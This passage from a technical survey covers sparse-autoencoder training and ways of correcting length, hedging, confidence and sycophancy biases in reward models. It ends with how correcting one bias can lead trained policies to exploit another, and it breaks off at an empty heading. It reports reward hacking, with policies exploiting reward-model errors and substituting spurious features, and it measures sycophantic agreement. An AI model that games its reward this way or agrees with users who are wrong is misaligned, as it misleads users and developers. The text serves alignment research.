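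They then tested whether the latents mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. For both crosscoders, using all the latents closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response. When the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents were ranked by length, the half most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the important latents in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking them by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models and only mislabelled its latents, which is why an analysis after training could recover so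 much.

### A short fine-tune on a different loss

An SAE can also improve considerably if the last part of its training uses another loss. Squared error does not directly measure how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions, so end-to-end training adds the KL divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's probabilities for the next word. This takes far more compute because every step has to run the language model as well as the SAE.

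Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used this loss only at the end. The fine-tuning loss is

½(‖a − â‖² + α·KL),

where α changes with every batch so that the two terms are equally large. In the main comparison, Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and used the new loss for the last 25 million, or 5%. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, these SAEs matched or beat ones trained end to end throughout, in about half the time. With 20 active latents they did worse, and the fine-tuning had not finished converging. Overall, the method removed 20–50% of the loss in prediction that the SAE had caused.

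Squared error penalises errors equally in every direction, but the language model's later layers depend on some directions more than others. Fine-tuning probably works by moving the remaining error into directions that matter less for prediction. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit by changing each of the SAE's weight matrices with a rank-two update, which can act along only two directions. Small corrections placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit but added almost nothing once the SAE had been fine-tuned, so the different methods seem to repair the same error.

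There is little reason to expect this to fix absorption, because the KL divergence depends only on the reconstruction. In the "snake" example, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the KL divergence is zero for both and training still favours the one with fewer active latents. Mixing does affect the reconstruction, so the new loss could change which features a latent mixes in. But an SAE that has too few latents, or is allowed too few active ones, still has to leave features out, and mixing can still help compensate for them.

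Tests of the features themselves gave mixed results. When Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs for 15 million tokens, those with an L1 penalty became better at detecting concepts with single latents and at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and often in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end, with the KL loss for the whole run, predicted text about as well as the fine-tuned ones but scored notably worse on absorption and several other tests.

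## Correcting a reward model after it has been trained

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers may have good reason not to retrain it. The original preference data may be unavailable, and new data from similar annotators may have the same flaw. The easiest alternative is to leave the model unchanged and correct its scores.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang and colleagues treat the score as a sum:

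r(x) = r*(x) + b(ℓ).

Here x is a prompt together with a response, r*(x) is the true reward, ℓ is the length of the response, and b is the unknown bias function. The method estimates b from scores and lengths alone, without human labels. Its two main assumptions are that the bias changes gradually with length and that the average true reward is the same at every length. If both hold, any trend in the average score as length increases must come from b.

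The method estimates the trend with local regression. For each response, it selects the responses closest in length, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line to their scores. The height of the line at length ℓ is the estimate of b(ℓ), up to a constant that cancels in any comparison of two scores. The method then repeats the fitting with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the fitted trend, so that a few unusual scores have little influence. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

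Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known. Local regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The largest average gain in accuracy, 3.11 points, came from subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before applying the regression. This variant made four of the models worse, by about one point at most.

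The same variant did badly on another test, which measured how much a language model's win rate varied when researchers told it to be more detailed or more concise. With one reward model as the judge, this variation was 9.0% after regression alone and 25.6% after the penalty and regression together. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strong on this test because the responses differed more in length.

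### When longer answers are better

The method's weakest point is its assumption that quality is unrelated to length. Suppose that long answers in a dataset really are better, with an average quality of 4 versus 2 for short ones, and that the reward model also gives long answers one undeserved point. The table shows the correction applied to two answers.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
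| True quality | 3 | 4 |
| Undeserved bonus for length | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 3 | 5 |
| Average score at this length | 2 | 5 |
| Score after the correction | 1 | 0 |
| Score after subtracting only the bonus | 3 | 4 |

The original scores ranked the two answers correctly, and the correction reverses that ranking. It takes three points from the long answer relative to the short one, although only one of them was undeserved. The other two reflect how much better long answers are on average. The corrected scores therefore measure each answer's quality only relative to other answers of the same length.

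A more flexible regression would not help, because the scores and lengths would look the same if quality were unrelated to length and the undeserved bonus were three points. A developer needs human labels, or pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality, to tell the two cases apart.

Another difficulty is that the regression pools responses to many prompts. A reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another. If responses to prompts that call for long answers happen to score higher, the regression will attribute the difference to length.

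In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences with five reward models and 64 responses to each prompt. On a set of general instructions, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average size of the correlation across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average among responses to the same prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to maths questions, the correction lowered the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 61.2%.

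### Deleting a direction

Fein and colleagues correct the representation instead of the score. They collect pairs of responses that differ only in the unwanted feature. For length, each pair consists of a correct solution to a school maths problem and a wordier version of the same solution. They record h, the vector that enters the reward model's last layer, and compute its average over the wordy solutions, m₊, and over the concise ones, m₋. The learned direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

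p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

The correction then deletes this direction from every h, with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1 the deletion is complete. To delete several directions at once, the method first makes them perpendicular to one another.

Because the last layer is linear, the corrected score is

w·h′ = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

Deleting a direction from the last layer's input is the same as changing that layer's weights. Unlike retraining the layer, it needs only examples of the unwanted feature, not new preference labels.

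### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers developed this technique on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from differences such as "he" minus "she" and removed it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hid the bias. After the correction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words stereotyped as female, such as "receptionist" and "caregiver".

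An algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two clusters without using any labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the chosen gender direction was deleted. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the deletion. Non-linearity was only part of the problem, because the boundary between the two clusters is flat and a linear rule could therefore still separate most of the words by their original bias. Deleting the chosen direction had left much of the information that a linear classifier could use.

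*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), deals with this by repetition. It trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction the classifier uses, trains another on what is left, and continues until linear classifiers do no better than chance.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for success. No linear predictor can predict the group better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the groups have the same average representation. The "if" part holds because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. With a convex loss, varying the output around its average never lowers the expected loss. If both groups have the same average representation, the predictor therefore does no better than one that always gives the output at that average.

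This also explains why a single deletion can be enough, since deleting the difference between two averages makes them equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such deletion protected word embeddings against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations. For two groups, let δ = m₊ − m₋, let μ be the overall average and let Σ be the covariance matrix of h, which records how its entries vary together. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

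h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Like the simple deletion, LEACE moves each representation only along δ, but it accounts for the variation in every direction when setting the distance. Variation unrelated to the feature therefore causes less unnecessary movement.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear functions of the representation. Suppose that after erasure, short answers have a value of −1 or +1 along some direction and long answers −3 or +3, with each sign equally common. Both groups average zero, but the squared value is 1 for every short answer and 9 for every long one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs a similar case for LEACE with two groups of two points in a plane. A reward model computes its score linearly from the last layer, so erasing the feature there avoids this problem. If the feature is erased in an earlier layer, later layers may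 recover it. *LEACE* therefore also describes a procedure that erases the feature at every layer.

A correction can be incomplete even for linear scores, because equal averages do not guarantee equal rankings, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If short answers always score 0, while long answers score +1 75% of the time and −3 otherwise, both groups average 0, but a long answer outscores a short one 75% of the time. Reward models are used to rank responses, so a developer should check rankings as well as averages.

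### Length, hedging and confidence in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, and four recent ones that score near the top of RewardBench2, a newer and harder benchmark. For each maths problem they had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a wordy correct one (477). An unbiased model should prefer the concise and wordy correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often. The table shows the effect of deleting the length direction. Its last two columns use RewardBench2, which they did not use to find the direction.

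| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers wordy correct solution | Correlation of score with length | RewardBench2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
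| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |

The DeBERTa model's correlation fell the most, but the model had little information other than length. It chose the concise correct solution about half the time, and its accuracy on RewardBench2 is about the same as guessing among four responses. After the length direction was removed, it chose each kind of correct solution less than half the time. It resembles the invented network C, whose representation contained length but not quality.

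The recent models had the opposite bias and penalised wordy solutions. The deletion recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four. Yet their scores correlated positively with length on RewardBench2, and the correlation rose after the correction. Someone who measured bias by this correlation would conclude that the models overvalued length and that the correction had made them worse. The maths test, which holds correctness fixed, indicates the opposite, at least for maths. This is a reason to distrust any correction that treats every correlation with length as an error.

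Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but Fein and colleagues designed their statistical test to rule out only losses of more than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. When the models picked the best of 64 maths answers, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of the DeBERTa model.

Deletion also worked well for hedging. All five models gave lower scores to answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding these words to a correct answer reduced how often the models preferred it to an incorrect one by 22.6 points on average. After Fein and colleagues deleted the hedging direction, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points.

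The corrected models still scored hedged and direct answers differently. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the correction, it scored the direct version higher 65.4% of the time on questions it could answer and 33.7% of the time on the others. The representation evidently already contained information about which answers were uncertain, but the preference for directness had masked it.

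Results were less predictable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They measured calibration as the correlation between that label and whether the model could identify the correct answer.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
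| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full deletion doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of it in the two Llama models. The Llama models were better calibrated at the start, so their confidence directions probably contained more information about correctness. The collapse at α = 1.5 occurs because the correction multiplies the component along a deleted direction by 1 − α, or −0.5, which halves the component and reverses its sign. The best α differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

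### Agreement with users who are wrong

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models could answer correctly and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is 12". When the opinion was wrong, the models still preferred a response that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers also added correct opinions to questions that the models otherwise got wrong, where agreeing with the user helps.

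To find a direction for sycophancy, they compared responses that gave the user's answer with responses that gave a different one. Deleting this direction often reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it had serious drawbacks. The table gives three examples.

| Reward model and dataset | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
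| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Across five models and four datasets, agreement with wrong users never fell without a fall in agreement with right ones.

A reward model can lose the direction for length and still judge whether a maths solution is correct, because length is weak evidence of correctness. Agreement with the user, by contrast, is useful evidence when the user is right. The model's error is to give agreement too much weight when the user is wrong, and deleting the agreement direction to fix this also removes information the model needs.

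To correct only the error, a developer would need a direction that separates agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to look for it. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was between 0.49 and 0.77 for sycophancy, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length. After one deletion, the probability for length fell close to 0.5 in most models but was still 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model.

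On this evidence, they divide biases into low-complexity ones, such as length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and high-complexity ones that resist the deletion of a direction. They put sycophancy and a weak preference for text typical of particular language models in the second group. The case for including this preference is less clear, because deleting one direction reduced the classifiers' success at detecting style to between 0.53 and 0.62.

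Entanglement can also be partial. If useful information lies along a direction at an angle θ to the deleted one, deletion leaves a fraction sin² θ of its squared length. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) measured this angle in language models. In early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so deleting one would leave only about 2% of the other's squared length. In middle layers, the cosine was below 0.2, so more than 96% would remain. The paper studied text-generating models rather than reward models, but its result suggests that Fein and colleagues might have had more success at a layer before the last.

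How the direction is constructed would also matter. A comparison of agreement with disagreement will tend to find agreement in general, as *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports. Its direction, the difference between two averages, was meant to capture sycophancy. Steering a language model with it reduced the model's agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30% under a neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual prompt used to find the direction.

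A more careful deletion can protect information that the developer can label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that linearly erases a feature while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. This is possible unless the feature's direction and the label's direction are exactly parallel. But the edit can stretch some representations, both signal and noise, by a factor of at least 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine of that angle is 0.99, the factor is about 7.

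### Editing through sparse features

If one direction mixes several features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate them. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on six reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B that favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and passed them through published SAEs trained on the original Llama model. From the first ten layers, they chose ten latents that were consistently more active on the formatted version. To correct a reward model, they set these latents to zero while it ran and replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions.

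RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. After the correction, the models' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs, where the incorrect response has the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the correct one does. It fell by 1.0 point when the formatting was the same. Some loss on easy pairs is unavoidable, because favoring better formatting had led the models to the right answer there. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point, so the main benefit is less dependence on formatting rather than better judgment of content.

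Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse decomposition is essential. For comparison, they computed the average difference between formatted and plain activations in each layer and subtracted it from the activations. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. But this edit is much cruder than deleting a direction, because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove. In one model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones, so the edit had apparently replaced a preference for formatting with a strong preference against it. Deleting a direction removes only as much of it as each representation contains, and Fein and colleagues' deletions reduced accuracy only slightly.

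The selected latents also mattered more in some models than in others. When Sun and colleagues corrected the Tulu reward model using latents chosen for a different reward model, Tulu's accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use sparse features to decide how to edit the last layer. They train an encoder on the differences between the representations of preferred and rejected responses, and assign one latent to each of several named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Measured differences, such as word counts, and deliberately rewritten responses teach each latent its attribute. They then compute C, the covariance between the representation and the latent's strength, and change the weights of the last layer to

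w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C.

This is the deletion described earlier, with C as the direction and λ in place of α. For a yes-or-no attribute, C even points along the difference between the two group averages. BiasReducer mainly adds a way to choose the edits. For each attribute, it uses the λ that changes the rewards most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. This cap limits the damage if the attribute is entangled with quality. For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by their influence on the rewards, without using labels, and combines up to four edits.

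Liu and colleagues compared this with two ways of further training the same reward models on data designed to reduce bias. The table gives average accuracy over five models.

| Test | Original model | Better of the two fine-tuning methods | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

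These gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points are large for a change to a single layer. However, all three tests focus on biases. In the first two, the worse response has the more appealing style, so relying less on style is bound to help. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edited models are still right only about half the time. On JudgeBiasBench, further fine-tuning beat BiasReducer for two of the five models.

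Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on the three tests by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points with a single edit along C, but by only about half a point on each when they used the latent's own dictionary direction instead. The sparse features were therefore useful for detecting the attributes, but their dictionary directions poorly identified what the reward model should stop using.

They also trained small language models against the original and edited versions of one reward model. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from an average of 274 words to 331 with the original version, but only to 285 with the edited one. Another language model judged the responses slightly better with the edited version than with the original. With longer training, the models could still learn to exploit errors that the edits had missed.

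### Changing the training instead

Changing how a reward model is trained can alter its representation, and so could repair even the invented network B, where quality and length share one direction. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a reward model with two final layers, one for length and one for quality, so that developers can use the quality score alone.

Curating training data can also overcorrect a bias. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models penalised correct but wordy solutions. Here the deletion corrected a bias that the data curation had probably caused.

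Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, look for conditions under which training provably separates the wanted features from the spurious ones. They assume that hidden variables generate each text through a reversible process, and that the developer can measure a stand-in S for the spurious feature, such as length. If the distribution of the spurious variables changes enough with S, a model that matches the data exactly recovers all the hidden variables independent of S, up to a reversible transformation. A reward model trained only on these variables cannot use the spurious feature.

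The theorem does not guarantee that the recovered variables include everything that makes an answer good. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, thoroughness depends on length, so the method discards it along with the bias. Huang and colleagues' subtraction has the same weakness, even though it is a completely different method.

To test the idea, Ng and colleagues trained reward models on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers, then varied how often the two appeared together in the test data. Their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a reward model trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of representation and 49% for random scores. This is evidence that the separation works, but a fixed phrase is much easier to separate from quality than the agreement that Fein and colleagues studied. The experiments also used BERT,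 a small language model from 2018.

Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem for developers who cannot measure the spurious feature. It shows that, under further assumptions, a developer can use several annotators who each respond to a different set of features to recover the features that all of them share. The shared features are the right ones only if no spurious feature influences every annotator. If all the annotators prefer longer answers, for example, the method will treat length as part of quality.

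## What happens when a model is trained against a corrected reward

After correcting a reward model for length bias, developers usually check it on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. The correction passes if the scores on that set no longer depend on length. Training a policy against the reward model then changes which responses the policy writes. The reward model now has to score responses that the audit distribution may not cover, and the correction can fail on them even though the original check was accurate.

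### Where training moves the policy

A policy trained only to maximise the reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref. Training maximises

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the average runs over responses from the policy π. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective is

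π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Training thus multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, if one response scores three points more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that judging the trained policy amounts to testing the reward model on the starting policy's responses, weighted exponentially by score. An error on a few rare responses hardly affects an average over the audit set, but it can dominate after training if those responses score highly.

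In the formula, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, and tests of ranking accuracy cannot detect a change in scale such as this doubling.

### Removing one bias can bring out another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting one spurious feature can lead training to exploit another. An example with two features shows the mechanism.

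Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 0.5 to confidence, although neither makes an answer better. Both features are normally distributed under the starting policy, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. This is plausible, because language models often hedge and elaborate when they are uncertain. In this linear case, training moves the average of the features by

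Σw/β,

where w holds the two weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. The table takes β = 1.

| Reward | Weights (length, confidence) | Shift in average length | Shift in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Length weight removed | (0, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, the weight on confidence raises confidence by half a standard deviation, and the weight on length lowers it by the same amount because longer answers are less confident. The two effects cancel, so a developer who examined the trained policy would see no sign that the reward model favours confidence. Removing the length weight therefore raises confidence by half a standard deviation, although the weight on confidence has not changed. Average length falls below its starting value because the reward for confidence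 favours shorter answers.

A developer who audited the weights would find nothing wrong, since the length weight is zero and the confidence weight hasn't changed. Removing only three quarters of the length weight leaves average length unchanged, but confidence still rises by 0.375. The full correction also reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.87 to 0.5, and a developer who rescaled them to their original spread would raise confidence by 0.87. Removing both weights would solve the problem, but only a developer who already suspected the confidence weight would remove it.

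### Classifying the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They compare the two on true reward, which is the quality the reward model should measure, and on the average of all spurious features except the one the correction targets.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
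|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The correction in the example counts as a substitution unless it also improves the answers. Any change in another spurious feature counts, even a decrease, so in practice researchers have to treat changes within statistical error as zero.

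Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much from the reward, in which case a smaller correction works better. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more thorough, and then no smaller correction improves on leaving the reward unchanged. Developers can distinguish the two by training with corrections of several strengths and plotting the true reward for each.

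### Why an audit set cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce the same results on an audit set. Their proof fits the example above if we add quality as a third feature, give it a weight of 1 in the reward, and let it alone determine the true reward. The three features are independent in the audit set. Four developers use the same reward model, audit set and correction, but each starts from a different policy. In this setting, removing the length weight changes the average of each remaining feature by the negative of that feature's correlation with length under the starting policy.

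| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers get the same ranking accuracy, the same correlation between score and length, and the same result on every other measure that uses only the audit set, because none of these measures depends on the starting policy. The results are the same even if the developers know the true quality of every audit response. Adding a test for sycophancy to the audit set would not help either, since it still would not measure the responses that the trained policy writes.

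The proof depends on the starting policies differing from the audit data. If the audit responses come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can predict the trained policy's averages without any training by weighting each response by exp(R/β). But these predictions are unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because the audit set then contains few of them.

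A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they have responses from both trained policies, the true reward of those responses, and measurements of all the other spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use averages of these quantities. The theorem also assumes that both policies exactly optimize their objectives and that rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses. Finally, it assumes that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Real features satisfy the last assumption only roughly. For example, a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks.

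The inputs are difficult to measure in practice. Developers use reward models because the true reward is hard to measure, and no list of spurious features is certain to be complete. A clean result therefore means only that none of the measured features changed on average.

The choice of audit set can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that depended on both length and its square, so the estimated length weight varied with the typical length of responses in the audit set. With one audit set, the estimate was 1.0, and subtracting it led to harmful substitution. With an audit set of shorter responses, the estimate was −1.4, so subtracting it increased the reward for length. True reward then rose because longer responses were better on average in this simulation.

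### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, a recent reward model that Fein and colleagues had studied. They used GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds for each value.

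| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and the stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right. MMLU is multiple choice. At λ = 8 the policy was wrong much more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty left both measures at about their original level, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

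The probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Recalibrating the stated confidence afterwards would not repair this, because it changes neither the answers nor their ranking by confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's preference for confident answers over hedged ones, which Fein and colleagues had already found. A length penalty further discourages hedging because hedges add tokens.

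The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 4, and the experiment does not show that optimizing for confidence caused the errors. The researchers did not measure how strongly the reward depended on confidence in the trained policies' responses, or whether those policies declined to answer more questions. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

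The strength of the penalty also seems to matter. With λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were small and at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The damage was clear only with λ = 8, which made responses considerably shorter than the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues think λ = 4 has the same effect in a weaker form, which four runs were too few to establish. The results are equally consistent with a moderate penalty being fairly safe.

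Sycophancy did not change reliably. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58% of the time with no penalty, 65% with λ = 4 and 60% with λ = 8. Such a change may still be worth watching for elsewhere, because sycophancy and length can be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour responses that endorse the behaviour. However, when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, it was not reliably correlated with length.

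### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training a policy for every correction. A policy generates N responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues used this method to test two corrections from the previous section: the regression that Huang and colleagues fit to scores and lengths, and the projection Fein and colleagues use to delete a length direction. A small Llama model generated 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions.

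The regression had almost eliminated the correlation between score and length when all prompts were pooled. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often an automated judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's. A rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | After regression | After projection | Win rate: regression | Win rate: projection |
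|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After the regression, all four recent reward models preferred shorter responses to the same prompt, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original dependence on length. On maths problems, the regression produced the opposite error, leaving all five models with a preference for longer solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most accuracy in maths, falling from 71.5% correct choices to 67.9%.

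The projection did better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improving the selected responses for four of them. The gains for the three Skywork models were under two points. This suggests that correcting one feature doesn't always make matters worse.

Even the correlation within prompts poorly predicted whether the responses improved. The projection left almost no dependence on length for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but produced the lowest win rate in the table. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the selected responses were slightly better than before, even though the regression created the strongest dependence on length. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so where quality fell, it may have fallen because of either overcorrection or substitution.

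The comparison between the two methods warrants caution. Fein and Lamparth helped develop the projection that performed better here. They ran the regression at its standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model, although Huang and colleagues had reported better results on RewardBench with a stronger setting. The win rate is also imperfectly adjusted for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the instructions about length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

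### From selection to training

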